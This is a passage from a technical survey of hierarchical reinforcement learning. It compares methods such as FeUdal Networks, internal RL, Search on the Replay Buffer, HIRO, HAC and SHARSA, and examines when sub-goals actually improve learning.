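The researchers decided against training both networks together on the environment's reward alone because g would then be just another set of internal numbers, and nothing would make it correspond to a direction of travel. They preferred directions to destinations because a worker can't reliably reach an arbitrary point in the space, and because the same direction can be useful in many places. The resulting agent scored significantly better than option-critic on Atari games.

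### Sub-goals that people can't read

A direction in a learned space changes what the worker does, but a person can't read it. To interpret the manager's sub-goals in *Montezuma's Revenge*, Vezhnevets and colleagues searched each recorded game for the later moment that best matched each direction. Many directions matched the same few moments, which corresponded to useful waypoints in the first room. This suggests that the sub-goals stood for waypoints, but it only shows where the agent went after receiving a direction in one kind of situation, not that the same direction would bring it to that waypoint from somewhere else.

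Klissarov and colleagues argue that hierarchy could help people supervise an agent, because a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" is much easier to follow and correct than a list of forces on a robot's joints. Sub-goals that people can't read don't have this advantage. An engineer who wants the agent to avoid the doorway can't look for "doorway" in the manager's output and block it. The engineer can overwrite the output, but would have to experiment to find out which numbers to use.

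### Sub-goals in a model of other agents

Sub-goals can also be learned from recorded behaviour, because agents' actions partly reveal the sub-goals they are pursuing. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the actions of such agents, then used what it had learned to control a new agent (*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*).

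They built two environments in which an agent has to visit coloured cells in a set order. One is a 7 by 7 grid with eight colours and four walls. In the other, the agent controls the eight joints of a simulated four-legged ant on a 4 by 4 grid with four colours and one wall. The layout changes in every episode. Stepping on the wrong colour ends the attempt, and the only reward is 1 for completing the whole sequence.

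In the grid world, every task consisted of fixed pairs of colours, and each pair was one sub-goal. With the colours numbered 0 to 7, the pairs were 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7. The training data covered 16 tasks of three pairs each, such as 0–1, 4–5, 2–3. The test task had six pairs: 0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7, 0–1, 2–3. No training task included any of the transitions between pairs in this sequence. For the ant, each sub-goal was a single colour, and the test sequence was 0, 1, 2, 3.

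The recordings contained observations and actions but no rewards, task descriptions or sub-goals. The researchers generated the grid-world recordings by computing shortest paths. For the ant recordings, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning and gave it hints about which way to go. They then trained a sequence model, the kind of network that underlies language models, to predict the next action from all the observations and actions so far. The model also learned to predict the next observation, which helped in the grid world.

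### Reading and steering the sequence model

Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether the sequence model represented sub-goals by training linear probes to identify the recorded agent's current sub-goal. Linear probes are simple classifiers that predict a given fact from a network's internal activations. The probes' accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through a six-layer network, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four pairs. They gave the correct sub-goal a higher probability as an agent got further along its path. Perfect accuracy isn't possible, because an agent's first few steps are often consistent with several sub-goals.

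A probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether it could direct behaviour, the researchers added a controller for each sub-goal. A controller is a matrix U that changes the activations e at one layer:

$$e\leftarrow e+Ue$$

They kept the sequence model fixed and trained each controller on recordings labelled with the correct sub-goals. They then let the model act while switching the controllers on in the order the test task required. The model completed these longer, unfamiliar sequences at a high rate.

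The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could still decode the sub-goal from later layers. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the later layers convert a sub-goal into individual moves, so a controller placed there would act too late to influence much of that process.

### Learning when to switch

These controllers depended on labels, which ordinary recordings lack. The researchers therefore trained a further network, the metacontroller, to produce controllers itself:

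1. An encoder reads the activations from the whole recording, including the future, and proposes a code of eight numbers at each step.
2. A switching unit outputs a number β between 0 and 1, using only the past.
3. The current code becomes a mix of the new proposal and the previous code: z = β × proposal + (1 − β) × previous z.
4. A decoder turns the code into a controller, which changes the sequence model's activations.

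The encoder needs information about the future because an agent on its way to red may begin with the same steps as one on its way to green. The metacontroller is trained to improve the prediction of each action, with a penalty for proposals that differ from random noise. While β is near 0, the proposal has no effect and can stay close to noise, so the penalty falls mainly on switches to a new code. This works much like Harb and colleagues' switching penalty, but it applies to information rather than to each stop.

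After training, β stayed close to 0 most of the time and jumped to nearly 1 when the recorded agent changed sub-goals. The jumps matched the changes almost perfectly, even for the ant, whose movements are continuous.

Keeping the sequence model fixed was essential. Training it together with the metacontroller produced, for most penalty settings, a single switch at the start of the recording, so one code covered the entire sequence, much as one option can take over a whole task in option-critic.

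The codes also steered the ant, but not reliably. Switching to a "go to blue" code at step 30 raised the share of attempts that reached the chosen colour from 23% to 36%. In a separate test, the ant went straight from colour 0 to colour 1, an order missing from the training data, 24% of the time when given a code for colour 1, up from 10% without it. The researchers had collected these codes from noisy samples, which may partly explain the modest gains.

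### Reinforcement learning on the controllers

In the last stage, called internal RL, a new policy replaces the encoder. This policy takes only past activations as input and chooses a code. The decoder and the sequence model carry out the code until the switching unit signals a change, and then the policy chooses again. Only this policy learns from the final reward.

This greatly reduces the number of decisions. If each code reliably led the agent through one pair of colours, a policy that picked among the four pairs at random would get all six choices right once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts. When the sequence model generated moves one at a time, it completed the task only about once in a million attempts, because it kept reproducing sequences from its training data.

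Kobayashi and colleagues compared internal RL with four alternatives, over 30 runs each. All of them failed to learn the test tasks within a million episodes:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning on the sequence model's individual actions.
- CompILE, an earlier method that also divides unlabelled recordings into segments.
- Internal RL with a new code at every step.
- Internal RL with a metacontroller and sequence model trained together.

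Internal RL reached a high success rate in both environments. The ant's success rate is relative to that of the expert, which completed 70% of attempts at the test task, so a score of 100% would mean success in 70% of attempts.

The version with a new code at every step also succeeded fairly often at the start but failed to improve, so lasting codes seem to matter for learning as well as for exploration. When the only reward comes at the end, the agent has to work out which of its choices led to it, and random variation in each choice makes this harder. An agent that chooses six codes has far fewer choices to sort out than one that chooses dozens of individual moves. The paper gives a mathematical argument for this in the simplest case, an episode with a single code.

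The experiment favoured the method in several ways. The tasks were built from sub-goals, and the test reused the same ones in a new order. Each environment had only one test sequence. The sequence model tolerated errors in the recordings, but the metacontroller needed nearly optimal ones to learn good codes, and human recordings would be messier. The metacontroller trained without labels, but the researchers chose its settings, including the strength of the penalty, by how well reinforcement learning later did on the test task. They chose settings for the alternatives the same way, but someone with unlabelled recordings and no test task would need another way to choose them. Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution and call for tests on larger models and tasks.

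### What supplies the sub-goals

| | Option-critic | FeUdal Networks | Internal RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of sub-goals | The task's reward | A manager that predicts which directions lead to reward | The behaviour of other agents |
| Form of a sub-goal | Implicit in where an option stops | A direction in a learned space | A code that produces a controller |
| Needed before sub-goals can form | Some reward | Some reward | Recordings of skilled agents |

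Whether an agent learns its sub-goals from reward or from recorded behaviour determines which mistakes it is likely to make. Suppose the agents recorded in the two rooms often went to (−5,−3) to recharge their batteries. A metacontroller trained on those recordings would probably learn a code for going there, even if the new agent has no battery. The new agent would then have to learn through reinforcement that the code is useless. Option-critic would not be trained to make the detour, because the detour earns no reward.

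Their positions reverse if the only reward comes at the end of a long sequence. Option-critic and the feudal manager have nothing to learn from until the agent completes the sequence by chance. The metacontroller can learn its codes without any reward, but only for things the recorded agents did. If none of them went through the doorway, the metacontroller can't learn that sub-goal from the recordings.

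## Choosing a sub-goal while acting

An agent with a set of candidate sub-goals still has to decide which one to head for from its current position, and how long to keep heading there. One way to choose is to compare the total cost of the route through each candidate. With a reward of −1 per step, the cost of going from state s to goal g through a sub-goal w is

$$C(w)=-V(s,w)-V(w,g)$$

Suppose the agent in the two rooms is at (−4,2) and its goal is (2,3). With correct values, the path to the goal is 11 steps through the doorway and 13 through the corner at (−1,3), so the agent chooses the doorway. If the value function doesn't account for the wall, the corner's estimated distance from the goal is 3 steps instead of 9. The estimated path through the corner is then 4 + 3 = 7 steps, while the path through the doorway is still 11. The agent walks into the corner and stays there, as it would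 if it followed the straight-line distance.

A much smaller error would have the same effect. The route through the doorway is only 2 steps shorter, so the agent picks the corner if it underestimates the distance from the corner to the goal by 3. An agent that picks the shortest estimated route from many candidates also tends to pick those whose lengths it underestimates most. Choosing sub-goals by value therefore doesn't avoid the value function's errors. It can still help when the values are accurate over short distances and poor over long ones, which is common.

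### Searching a graph of remembered states

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, relied on this difference. Their agent learns a goal-conditioned policy and its value function in the usual way, then uses them as follows:

1. The program takes observations from the replay buffer as the nodes of a graph.
2. It estimates the number of steps between each pair of nodes from the value function, and links the pairs whose estimate is below a cap.
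3. It adds the current state and the goal to the graph and finds the shortest path between them.
4. The policy heads for the first waypoint on that path. If the goal is within the cap and no farther away than the waypoint, the policy heads straight for the goal.

As the agent moves, the program repeats the last two steps. In the two rooms, with a cap of 7 steps, the graph has no direct link from the start to the goal, but it links the start to the doorway and the doorway to the goal.

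The cap protects the agent from poor estimates of long distances only when the estimates themselves are large. If the value function doesn't account for the wall, it estimates that the corner is 3 steps from the goal, so that link stays in the graph. Eysenbach and colleagues call such a link a "wormhole", because the search treats it as a way to teleport. The two rooms have only 71 cells, but these form 4,970 ordered pairs, and one badly wrong estimate can spoil the route.

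To improve the distance estimates, the researchers had the network output a probability for each possible number of steps, with a final category for "this many or more", because an ordinary network can't represent the infinite distance to an unreachable place. They also trained several value networks independently and combined their estimates, so that one network's mistake would be less likely to make distant places appear close.

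In tests in simulated houses, the agent saw only images and reached about 90% of goals up to 20 steps away, while the success of the other methods fell quickly with distance. Using several value networks raised success by 10–20% for goals at least 10 steps away. Without the probabilities over distances, the agent did worse than one that moved at random. In 22 unfamiliar houses, the agent searched over 1,000 random observations of each house and reached almost 80% of goals 10 steps away and 40% of goals 20 steps away. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning without search reached under 20% of goals at 10 steps and almost none at 20.

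The new method did better than an earlier graph-search method, and the gain seems to come from choosing better waypoints rather than from being better at walking to them. Without search, the earlier method's policy was better at walking to a goal than the new one, and putting that policy into the new method did not change the results. But the new method's distance estimates were better at predicting which places the policy could reach.

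In *Proposing Hierarchical Goal-Conditioned Policy Planning in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Rens suggests searching a tree of short policies that the agent has already trained, each with a known start and end. This should make wormholes less likely, but Rens has not yet evaluated the idea.

### Aiming for the middle

Adding up the two halves of a route leaves many sub-goals tied. Chane-Sane, Schmid and Laptev (2021), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Subgoals*, use the longer half instead:

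$$C(w)=\max\bigl(|V(s,w)|,\;|V(w,g)|\bigr)$$

This cost is lowest for a sub-goal halfway along a short route. The table compares both costs for the trip from (−4,2) to (2,3).

| Sub-goal | Sum, correct values | Longer half, correct values | Sum, wall ignored | Longer half, wall ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), the doorway | 11 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| (−2,1) | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| (−1,3), the corner | 13 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
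| (0,2), part of the wall | unreachable | unreachable | 7 | 4 |

With correct values, only the doorway and its neighbour (−1,0) have a cost as low as 6. This is partly luck, because the rule favours cells near the halfway point, whether or not they are doorways. If the goal were (5,3), the best sub-goal would be (1,0), just beyond the doorway. For a trip within the left room, the rule would pick a cell in that room, whereas an agent that always headed for the doorway would make a long detour.

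The last row shows that a value function can also make an impossible state, such as a pose a robot cannot take, look close to both ends of the route. Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore train their high-level policy on states that the agent has visited, giving more weight to those that look closer to both ends. When they left out this safeguard, the proposed sub-goals were far from the true midpoints and the agent failed on the hardest routes in a U-shaped maze. In the two rooms, the safeguard would exclude the wall cell but not the corner, which the agent has visited.

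These sub-goals are called imagined because the agent never heads for them. During training, the program penalises the difference between the actions the policy would take towards the final goal and those it would take towards the midpoint. If the agent can already walk from (−4,2) to (−1,0), it can begin its trip to (2,3) in the same way. The policy is also trained to maximise its estimated value for the final goal, so a poor midpoint influences where the agent goes but doesn't fully determine it. After training, the agent no longer needs the high-level policy and acts on the final goal alone.

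Chane-Sane and colleagues compared this approach with LEAP, an earlier method that uses the value function to plan a sequence of sub-goals while the agent is acting. In four mazes, a simulated ant trained with imagined sub-goals often learned the hardest routes within 500,000 steps. LEAP needed far more experience, did worse as the goals got farther away, and used much more computation while acting. This suggests that sub-goals can be more useful for training an agent than for directing it. Better sub-goals would still have helped, since the ant learned even faster when the researchers replaced the learned midpoints with midpoints from a planned route.

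### Learning a high-level policy

An agent can also learn which sub-goals to choose from the reward they lead to. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method of this kind called HIRO. Every c steps, a high-level policy looks at the current state and outputs a desired change g in that state. A low-level policy then picks the actions, and its reward at each step is minus the distance that remains:

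$$r_t=-\lVert s_t+g_t-s_{t+1}\rVert$$

The program updates g after every step so that the target stays in the same place. If the agent is at (−4,2) and the high-level policy sets g to "4 right, 2 down", g becomes "3 right, 2 down" after one step to the right. The high-level policy's reward is the sum of the environment's rewards over the c steps.

HIRO follows the feudal pattern of managers and workers, but its sub-goals are positions and joint angles instead of directions in a learned space. People can read these sub-goals, and the low-level policy gets a meaningful reward from the start. When Nachum and colleagues switched to sub-goals in a learned space, the success rate fell to zero on all three of their navigation tasks.

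In Ant Maze, a simulated ant had to walk around a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, walking straight ahead would jam a movable block in the ant's path, so the ant had to go around the block and push it aside. In Ant Fall, the ant had to push a block into a chasm and walk across. The best policies found within 10 million steps succeeded in 99%, 92% and 66% of attempts respectively, averaged over ten runs. A single policy without sub-goals made almost no progress.

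*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) introduced hierarchical actor-critic (HAC), a method that can have more than two levels. Each level gives a sub-goal to the level below, which has up to H attempts to reach it before the level above chooses again. With three levels and H = 5, one choice at the top can last for up to 25 moves. In all the tasks tested, agents with three levels did better than agents with two, which did better than a single policy.

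### Learning from a low level that keeps changing

Both levels train at the same time, so the high-level policy can learn from outdated records. Suppose that early in training, the high-level policy chooses the doorway as the sub-goal for an agent at (−4,2). The low-level policy is still unreliable, and it moves the agent right three times and then up, into the corner. The replay buffer now holds a record in which choosing the doorway led to the corner. A week later, the low-level policy can reach the doorway reliably, but the high-level policy is still learning from the old record.

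HIRO deals with this by relabelling the sub-goal in the record. It looks for a sub-goal that would make today's low-level policy take the same actions, and gives each candidate g̃ the score

$$-\tfrac12\sum_i \lVert a_i-\mu(s_i,\tilde g_i)\rVert^2$$

Here a_i is the recorded action, and μ(s_i, g̃_i) is the action the current low-level policy would take in the same state. The program tries ten candidates: the original sub-goal, the actual change in state, and eight random variations on that change. It keeps the one with the highest score.

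In the example, the recorded moves are (1,0) three times and then (0,1). Suppose the improved low-level policy, given the doorway as its sub-goal, would move down, (0,−1), from each cell where those moves were made. The squared differences from the recorded moves are 2, 2, 2 and 4, which gives the doorway a score of −5. If the same policy would repeat the recorded moves when given the corner as its sub-goal, the corner scores 0 and becomes the new label. The record then correctly pairs choosing the corner with reaching it.

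Relabelling made little difference on the easier tasks, where ignoring the problem worked quite well, but it helped considerably on Ant Push and Ant Fall. Nachum and colleagues also tried training the low-level policy first and then freezing it, which removes the problem. This worked better than HIRO on a simple task of collecting apples and avoiding bombs, but worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the ant needed different skills at different stages and couldn't learn them in advance.

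HAC's remedy is simpler. If the agent misses a sub-goal, the program replaces it in the record with the state the agent reached, whatever the current low-level policy would do. The high-level policy learns as if the low-level policy were already perfect, but it never learns what happens when it proposes a sub-goal that is too far to reach in H steps. Suppose H = 6 and the high-level policy at (−4,2) proposes (2,3), which is 11 steps away. The agent always falls short, so every record shows some nearer cell as the sub-goal. The network therefore has no data on proposing (2,3) from there, and its estimate for that sub-goal may be far too high.

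Levy and colleagues therefore test some of the sub-goals. During a test, the lower levels act without exploratory noise, and the high-level policy receives a penalty of −H if they miss the sub-goal. Proposing (2,3) from the start would then score −6. Proposing the doorway and then (2,3) would score −1, since the high-level policy loses 1 for each sub-goal that doesn't end at the final goal. Agents did much worse without tests, or when the program penalised every miss, including those caused by the noise.

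HIRO evaluates a sub-goal by what the current low-level policy would do with it, while HAC mostly evaluates it by what a perfect one would do. Levy and colleagues found that HAC clearly outperformed HIRO on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, reaching with a robot arm and walking an ant to a target. However, unlike HIRO, HAC also relabelled goals in hindsight at both levels, so the result doesn't show which way of correcting sub-goals is better. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared HIRO's and HAC's relabelling more directly, in a U-shaped ant maze. HIRO's worked better, and both worked better than none.

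### Avoiding sub-goals with uncertain outcomes

A sub-goal within reach may still be a poor choice if the low-level policy reaches it only some of the time. Srivastava and Jerath (2026) give the example of a narrow doorway that the agent might not get through and a nearby hallway junction that it can reach reliably. Their method, *S3* (stable subgoal selection), favours the junction.

A network learns to predict where the agent will be c steps after receiving a given sub-goal. Its output is a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions, so it can represent cases where the agent either gets through or gets stuck. The method then computes the total variance of the predicted positions, and the high-level policy receives an extra reward based on the potential

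$$\Phi(s,g)=-\beta\,\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\operatorname{Cov}(s_{t+c}\mid s,g)\bigr)$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that when the sub-goal is the doorway, the agent ends up there half the time and in the corner at (−1,3) the other half. The variance is 0.25 in x and 2.25 in y, so the penalty is 2.5β. If the agent always reaches (−1,0) when told to, the penalty for that sub-goal is 0.

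Srivastava and Jerath argue that the extra reward, being based on a potential, leaves the best policy unchanged. If so, the penalty can guide the agent during training but gives it no reason to be cautious once it is fully trained.

The penalty also measures how scattered the outcomes are, not how far they are from the sub-goal. If the agent walked into the corner every time it was told to go to (2,3), the variance and the penalty would both be 0. The average squared distance from the sub-goal, which the researchers list as an alternative, would penalize this mistake.

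They added the method to HRAC, an earlier algorithm that limits sub-goals to those the agent can reach within a set number of steps, and compared the combination with HRAC alone and with HIRO. Each algorithm had five runs of 5 million steps.

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Ant Push | 18.6% | 13.4% | 18.0% |
| Ant Maze | 82.7% | 79.0% | 83.2% |

The method clearly helped only on Ant Fall, where a small error in pushing the block can make the goal unreachable. It made no real difference in the maze, which has no such traps. The results for Ant Push are too noisy to rank the methods. HRAC's standard error there equals its average, which can happen only if a single run produced all the successes. The same is true of HIRO on Ant Fall. HIRO's 5.9% on that task is also far below the 66% that Nachum and colleagues reported, although they trained for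 twice as long and counted the best policy from each run.

### How long to keep a sub-goal

An agent that keeps a sub-goal for too long can't respond to unexpected events. Suppose the agent in the two rooms is heading for the doorway when a random event moves it to (1,2), 2 steps from its goal. If it has to reach the doorway first, it walks 3 steps back there and then 5 to the goal, whereas if it can choose again, it goes straight to the goal.

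Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways that committing to sub-goals can worsen an agent's performance. The first is holding on to each sub-goal at run time. The second is training the high-level policy on the assumption that it will have to do so, which changes the sub-goals it learns to select. They illustrate both with a small grid in which each step carries a penalty of 1 and a random event can displace the agent during its trip.

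| | Keeps each sub-goal until it ends | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to keep sub-goals | −12 | −11 |
| Trained to choose again | −14 | −8 |

Letting the first policy choose its sub-goal again while acting saves one step on average, and retraining it to act this way saves three more. The policy in the second row does worst if it has to keep its sub-goals, because it can pick a sub-goal just for the first step it leads to.

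Liu and Jing prove that, in a two-level agent, choosing a sub-goal again at every step is at least as good as any other schedule if the high-level policy is optimal for the schedule it was trained on and the low-level policies stay fixed. Intuitively, the agent can always choose its current sub-goal again, so a fresh choice can't be worth less than continuing. The same comparison makes the options in option-critic shrink. With more levels, the proof also requires that the higher levels be able to choose anything a lower level can. Without this condition, the intermediate policies may optimize rewards of their own, and the paper gives an example in which choosing again from the top makes the result worse.

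The theorem doesn't cover a high-level policy with faulty values. Suppose the agent's estimates favour the corner when it is at (−2,2) and the doorway when it is at (−2,3). If it chooses its sub-goal again at every step, it will move up and down between the two cells forever. Keeping either sub-goal for a few steps would break the loop.

Choosing again at run time helped trained agents more often than this example might suggest. Liu and Jing changed only how often agents trained with HAC chose a sub-goal. The success rate rose from 49.1% to 72.1% on a randomised task in which an ant had to reach a target. On three other tasks it rose by only two or three percentage points, and on two of those the gain was smaller than the variation between runs.

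They also trained option-critic agents on a four-room grid with random disturbances. In the slip version, a move took the agent to a random neighbouring cell with probability 1/3. In the teleport version, the agent jumped to a random cell with the same probability and could also slip. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal.

| Disturbance and number of options | Keeps each option | Chooses again at every step | Also trained for choosing again |
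|---|---|---|---|
| Slip, 4 options | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slip, 8 options | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Teleport, 4 options | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Teleport, 8 options | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

Choosing again shortened the average trip in all 12 settings tested, including some with other probabilities. In these four, changing both the training and the run-time behaviour shortened the average trip more than changing the run-time behaviour alone.

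But while they were learning, the agents in the last column followed each option to its end, and the program used that experience to estimate what would happen if they could switch at any time. Agents that switched at every step from the beginning of training did worse. Following an option for a while takes an agent to places it would rarely reach if it kept changing direction, so commitment helps with exploration even when it is a handicap later.

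This may explain why Srivastava and Jerath found that the shortest commitment was not the best. They trained their ant in the maze with sub-goals that lasted 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps. The ant finished fastest with 10 and did somewhat worse with 5, and its learning was unstable with 50 or more. They used the same interval for training and testing, so the result doesn't show whether an ant trained with 10-step sub-goals would do better if it could choose new ones more often after training.

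Choosing a sub-goal also takes computation, which Liu and Jing's returns do not include. A small high-level network uses little, but a graph search has to compare the current state with every remembered one. Eysenbach and colleagues reduced the computation by calculating the distances between remembered states in advance, so each new choice required only the distances from the current state to the remembered states and from those states to the goal.

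## Testing whether sub-goals help and what failed

An agent can select sub-goals and solve its task even if the sub-goals didn't help. Any Markov decision process can be solved by choosing one move at a time, so sub-goals can only help an agent learn the task sooner or with less computation. Testing whether they do requires comparing the hierarchical agent with a flat one, which has no sub-goals but gets the same information, practice and computing time.

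The practice counted should include the practice used to find the sub-goals. Suppose finding the doorway and learning to reach it takes 100,000 steps, and each goal in the right room then takes 20,000 fewer steps to learn. The agent needs five goals to save as many steps as it used on the doorway, so an agent with only one goal would have done better without the sub-goal. Klissarov and colleagues think the central question about hierarchy is whether the savings make up for the effort of discovery, and how long that takes.

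Their survey lists several possible benefits, and each calls for a different comparison.

| Claimed benefit | Why sub-goals might help | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | The agent keeps heading somewhere, so it gets farther than with random single moves | Train a flat agent on experience that a hierarchical agent collected |
| Credit assignment (working out which choices led to a reward) | A few sub-goals are easier to sort out than hundreds of moves | Train both agents on the same recordings, so that neither can explore |
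| Transfer | The agent can reuse a skill for a new goal | Change the goal, and count the practice that went into the skill |
| Planning | One prediction covers many steps, so fewer errors build up | Give both agents the same model of the environment and the same computing time |

### Better experience or easier learning

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) ran the first of these comparisons in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, using four tasks in which a simulated ant had to get through a maze or push blocks. Hierarchical methods, including HIRO, did well, while flat agents made almost no progress.

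The researchers then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. It took 70% of its training data from its own attempts and 30% from the hierarchical agent's. It also used multi-step rewards, adding up the actual rewards over three steps and estimating the rest. The shadow agent did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. Multi-step rewards were not enough without the hierarchical agent's data.

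The shadow agent still needed a hierarchical agent to explore for it, so the researchers also tried two simpler exploration methods. One alternated between a flat policy trained on the task and another trained to reach random goals. The other trained five flat policies on the task and picked one at random for each stretch of an attempt. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks, and both usually did better when they kept a policy for several steps instead of switching at every step.

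Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks came from exploration. They did not test transfer. Their flat methods used a separate network for each policy, as hierarchical agents do, and did worse without it.

Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, using NetHack, a dungeon game that takes tens of thousands of turns to win. Their high-level policy sets the weights on five rewards, such as those for revealing the map, eating and finding better armour, instead of picking places to go. The low-level policy then pursues the weighted sum. During 40 billion steps of training, this agent learned more slowly than the others at first, overtook them after about 5 billion steps and finished with the highest score.

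If the high-level policy helped by connecting choices to distant rewards, making it short-sighted should lower the agent's score. An agent with discount factor γ mostly considers the next 1/(1 − γ) steps. The flat agent's score improved as γ rose to 0.9995, or about 2,000 steps, and collapsed beyond that. The hierarchical agent's score hardly depended on the high-level policy's discount factor. Even with a value near 0.99, or about 100 steps, it beat the flat agent at 0.9995. This is good evidence that far-sighted selection of sub-goals wasn't the source of the gain. But the low-level policy's discount factor stayed at 0.999, so part of the agent still considered about 1,000 steps.

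But hierarchy doesn't automatically improve exploration. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), a hierarchical agent trained only on the task's reward did no better than flat agents. Flat agents with extra rewards for useful behaviour got stuck in poor strategies. The best agent had both the hierarchy and the extra rewards, so an experiment that adds both at once can't show what either would do alone.

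### When neither agent can explore

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, so sub-goals would be useless there if their only benefit were exploration. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this setting, with 85 datasets, 8 types of environment and 6 ready-made algorithms. One of the algorithms, HIQL, is hierarchical. It learns a single value function and uses it to train both a high-level policy, which picks a state a fixed number of steps ahead as the sub-goal, and a low-level policy, which chooses actions to reach it.

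In a large ant maze, HIQL reached 90% of goals, while a flat agent with the same kind of value function reached 16%. Zhou and Kao (2025) investigated why in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*. One explanation is that a single move barely changes the value of a distant goal. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, moving one step closer raises the value by about 0.91 if the goal is 10 steps away, but by only 0.007 if it is 500 steps away. Small errors in the value function can easily hide the second difference, so a nearby sub-goal makes good and bad moves easier to tell apart.

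To test this, Zhou and Kao trained a flat policy that used nearby sub-goals to judge its moves. It reached 55% of goals, so the explanation accounts for only part of the gap. They attribute the rest to the training examples, because a recording usually contains good moves for reaching wherever the ant was a few steps later, but seldom for reaching a distant goal.

They therefore trained a low-level policy on nearby goals and trained a flat policy to imitate it. The flat policy is given only the distant goal, but it learns to move as the low-level policy would towards a later state in the same recording. It imitates more strongly when that state is closer to the goal. On all 20 datasets tested, the flat policy did about as well as HIQL or better. In the giant maze for a simulated humanoid, it succeeded in 35% of attempts, compared with 12% for HIQL. The agent used sub-goals only during training,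 as with Chane-Sane and colleagues' imagined sub-goals.

### Long chains of estimates

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data could also make sub-goals unnecessary, using up to a billion recorded steps for each of four hard OGBench tasks. The tasks were a giant humanoid maze, two button puzzles and the rearrangement of eight cubes with a robot arm. Standard flat methods levelled off far below full success, and all of them failed completely with the eight cubes. Networks up to 35 times larger, longer training and seven other changes did not solve the problem.

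Park and colleagues argue that long tasks cause two separate difficulties. First, a value function builds each estimate from the next, so errors accumulate. They demonstrated this with a simulated combination lock, in which a wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. A network that updated its values over 64 steps at a time had much smaller value errors than one that used single steps, even though both fitted their training targets about equally well. Second, the best next move can depend on a distant goal in a complicated way, which makes the policy hard to learn even from perfect values.

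The researchers' method, SHARSA, uses multi-step updates to address the first difficulty and a high-level policy to address the second. It generates possible sub-goals that resemble states in the recordings, then picks the one with the highest estimated value. Only SHARSA and a close variant made meaningful progress on all four tasks.

A flat method, DCRL, has since overtaken it on average. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) describes how DCRL repeatedly cuts a recording in half, learns the lengths of the shortest pieces first, and then combines them into longer ones. A stretch of 1,024 steps takes 10 rounds of combining, compared with a chain of 1,023 single-step updates. A second training objective joins parts of different recordings to find shorter routes. When the researchers had the network learn long stretches first, success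 in the humanoid maze fell from 93% to 18%.

The table shows the percentage of successful attempts in their comparison.

| Task | Flat, single-step updates | Flat, multi-step updates | SHARSA, with sub-goals | DCRL, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant humanoid maze | 3 | 78 | 42 | 93 |
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 19 | 92 | 90 | 100 |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 13 | 53 | 55 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 20 | 21 | 74 | 37 |
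| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 11 | 49 | 55 | 64 |

Comparing SHARSA with single-step updates suggests that sub-goals help on every task, but against multi-step updates it is far ahead only with four cubes and modestly ahead with eight. Jeon and Lee note that the cube tasks are shorter than the humanoid maze, so length alone can't explain where hierarchy helps. The second difficulty may partly explain it. In Park and colleagues' tests, adding a high-level policy to an agent that only imitated the recordings gave it some success with eight cubes, even without a value function. DCRL's flat policy also succeeds 5% of the time, but the method assumes that actions have predictable results, which real robots can't guarantee.

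### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies asked different questions. Nachum and colleagues' ants collected their own data, so better exploration could help them, while agents trained on recordings can benefit only from learning more from the same data. Multi-step rewards helped in both lines of work. They were important for the shadow agent and account for much of the improvement in the table.

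The rest comes largely from the value functions. In the giant humanoid maze with OGBench's standard recordings, HIQL scored 12% and Zhou and Kao's flat policy scored 35%. But Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) kept HIQL's two levels, improved the values it uses to choose sub-goals, and reached 92% in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. With a billion steps of data, the flat DCRL won. A better value function can reverse the ranking, so a win for either design is weak evidence about hierarchy unless both agents have equally good value functions.

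Comparisons on physical robots often change even more things at once. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), a robot placed 3 of 15 fruits correctly with a flat policy, 9 with a simple hierarchy and 12 with a carefully designed one. The hierarchies added a vision-language model as a planner, so the improvement might come from the knowledge stored in that model rather than from dividing the task into sub-goals. The difference between 9 and 12 could also be due to chance.

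### Locating a failure

When a hierarchical agent fails, the overall success rate doesn't show which level is at fault. A tester can find out as follows:

1. Supply correct sub-goals by hand, one at a time, and measure how often the low-level policy reaches each.
2. Supply the whole sequence and measure how often the agent completes the task.
3. Keep the low-level policy fixed, let the agent choose, and compare its sub-goals with the correct ones.

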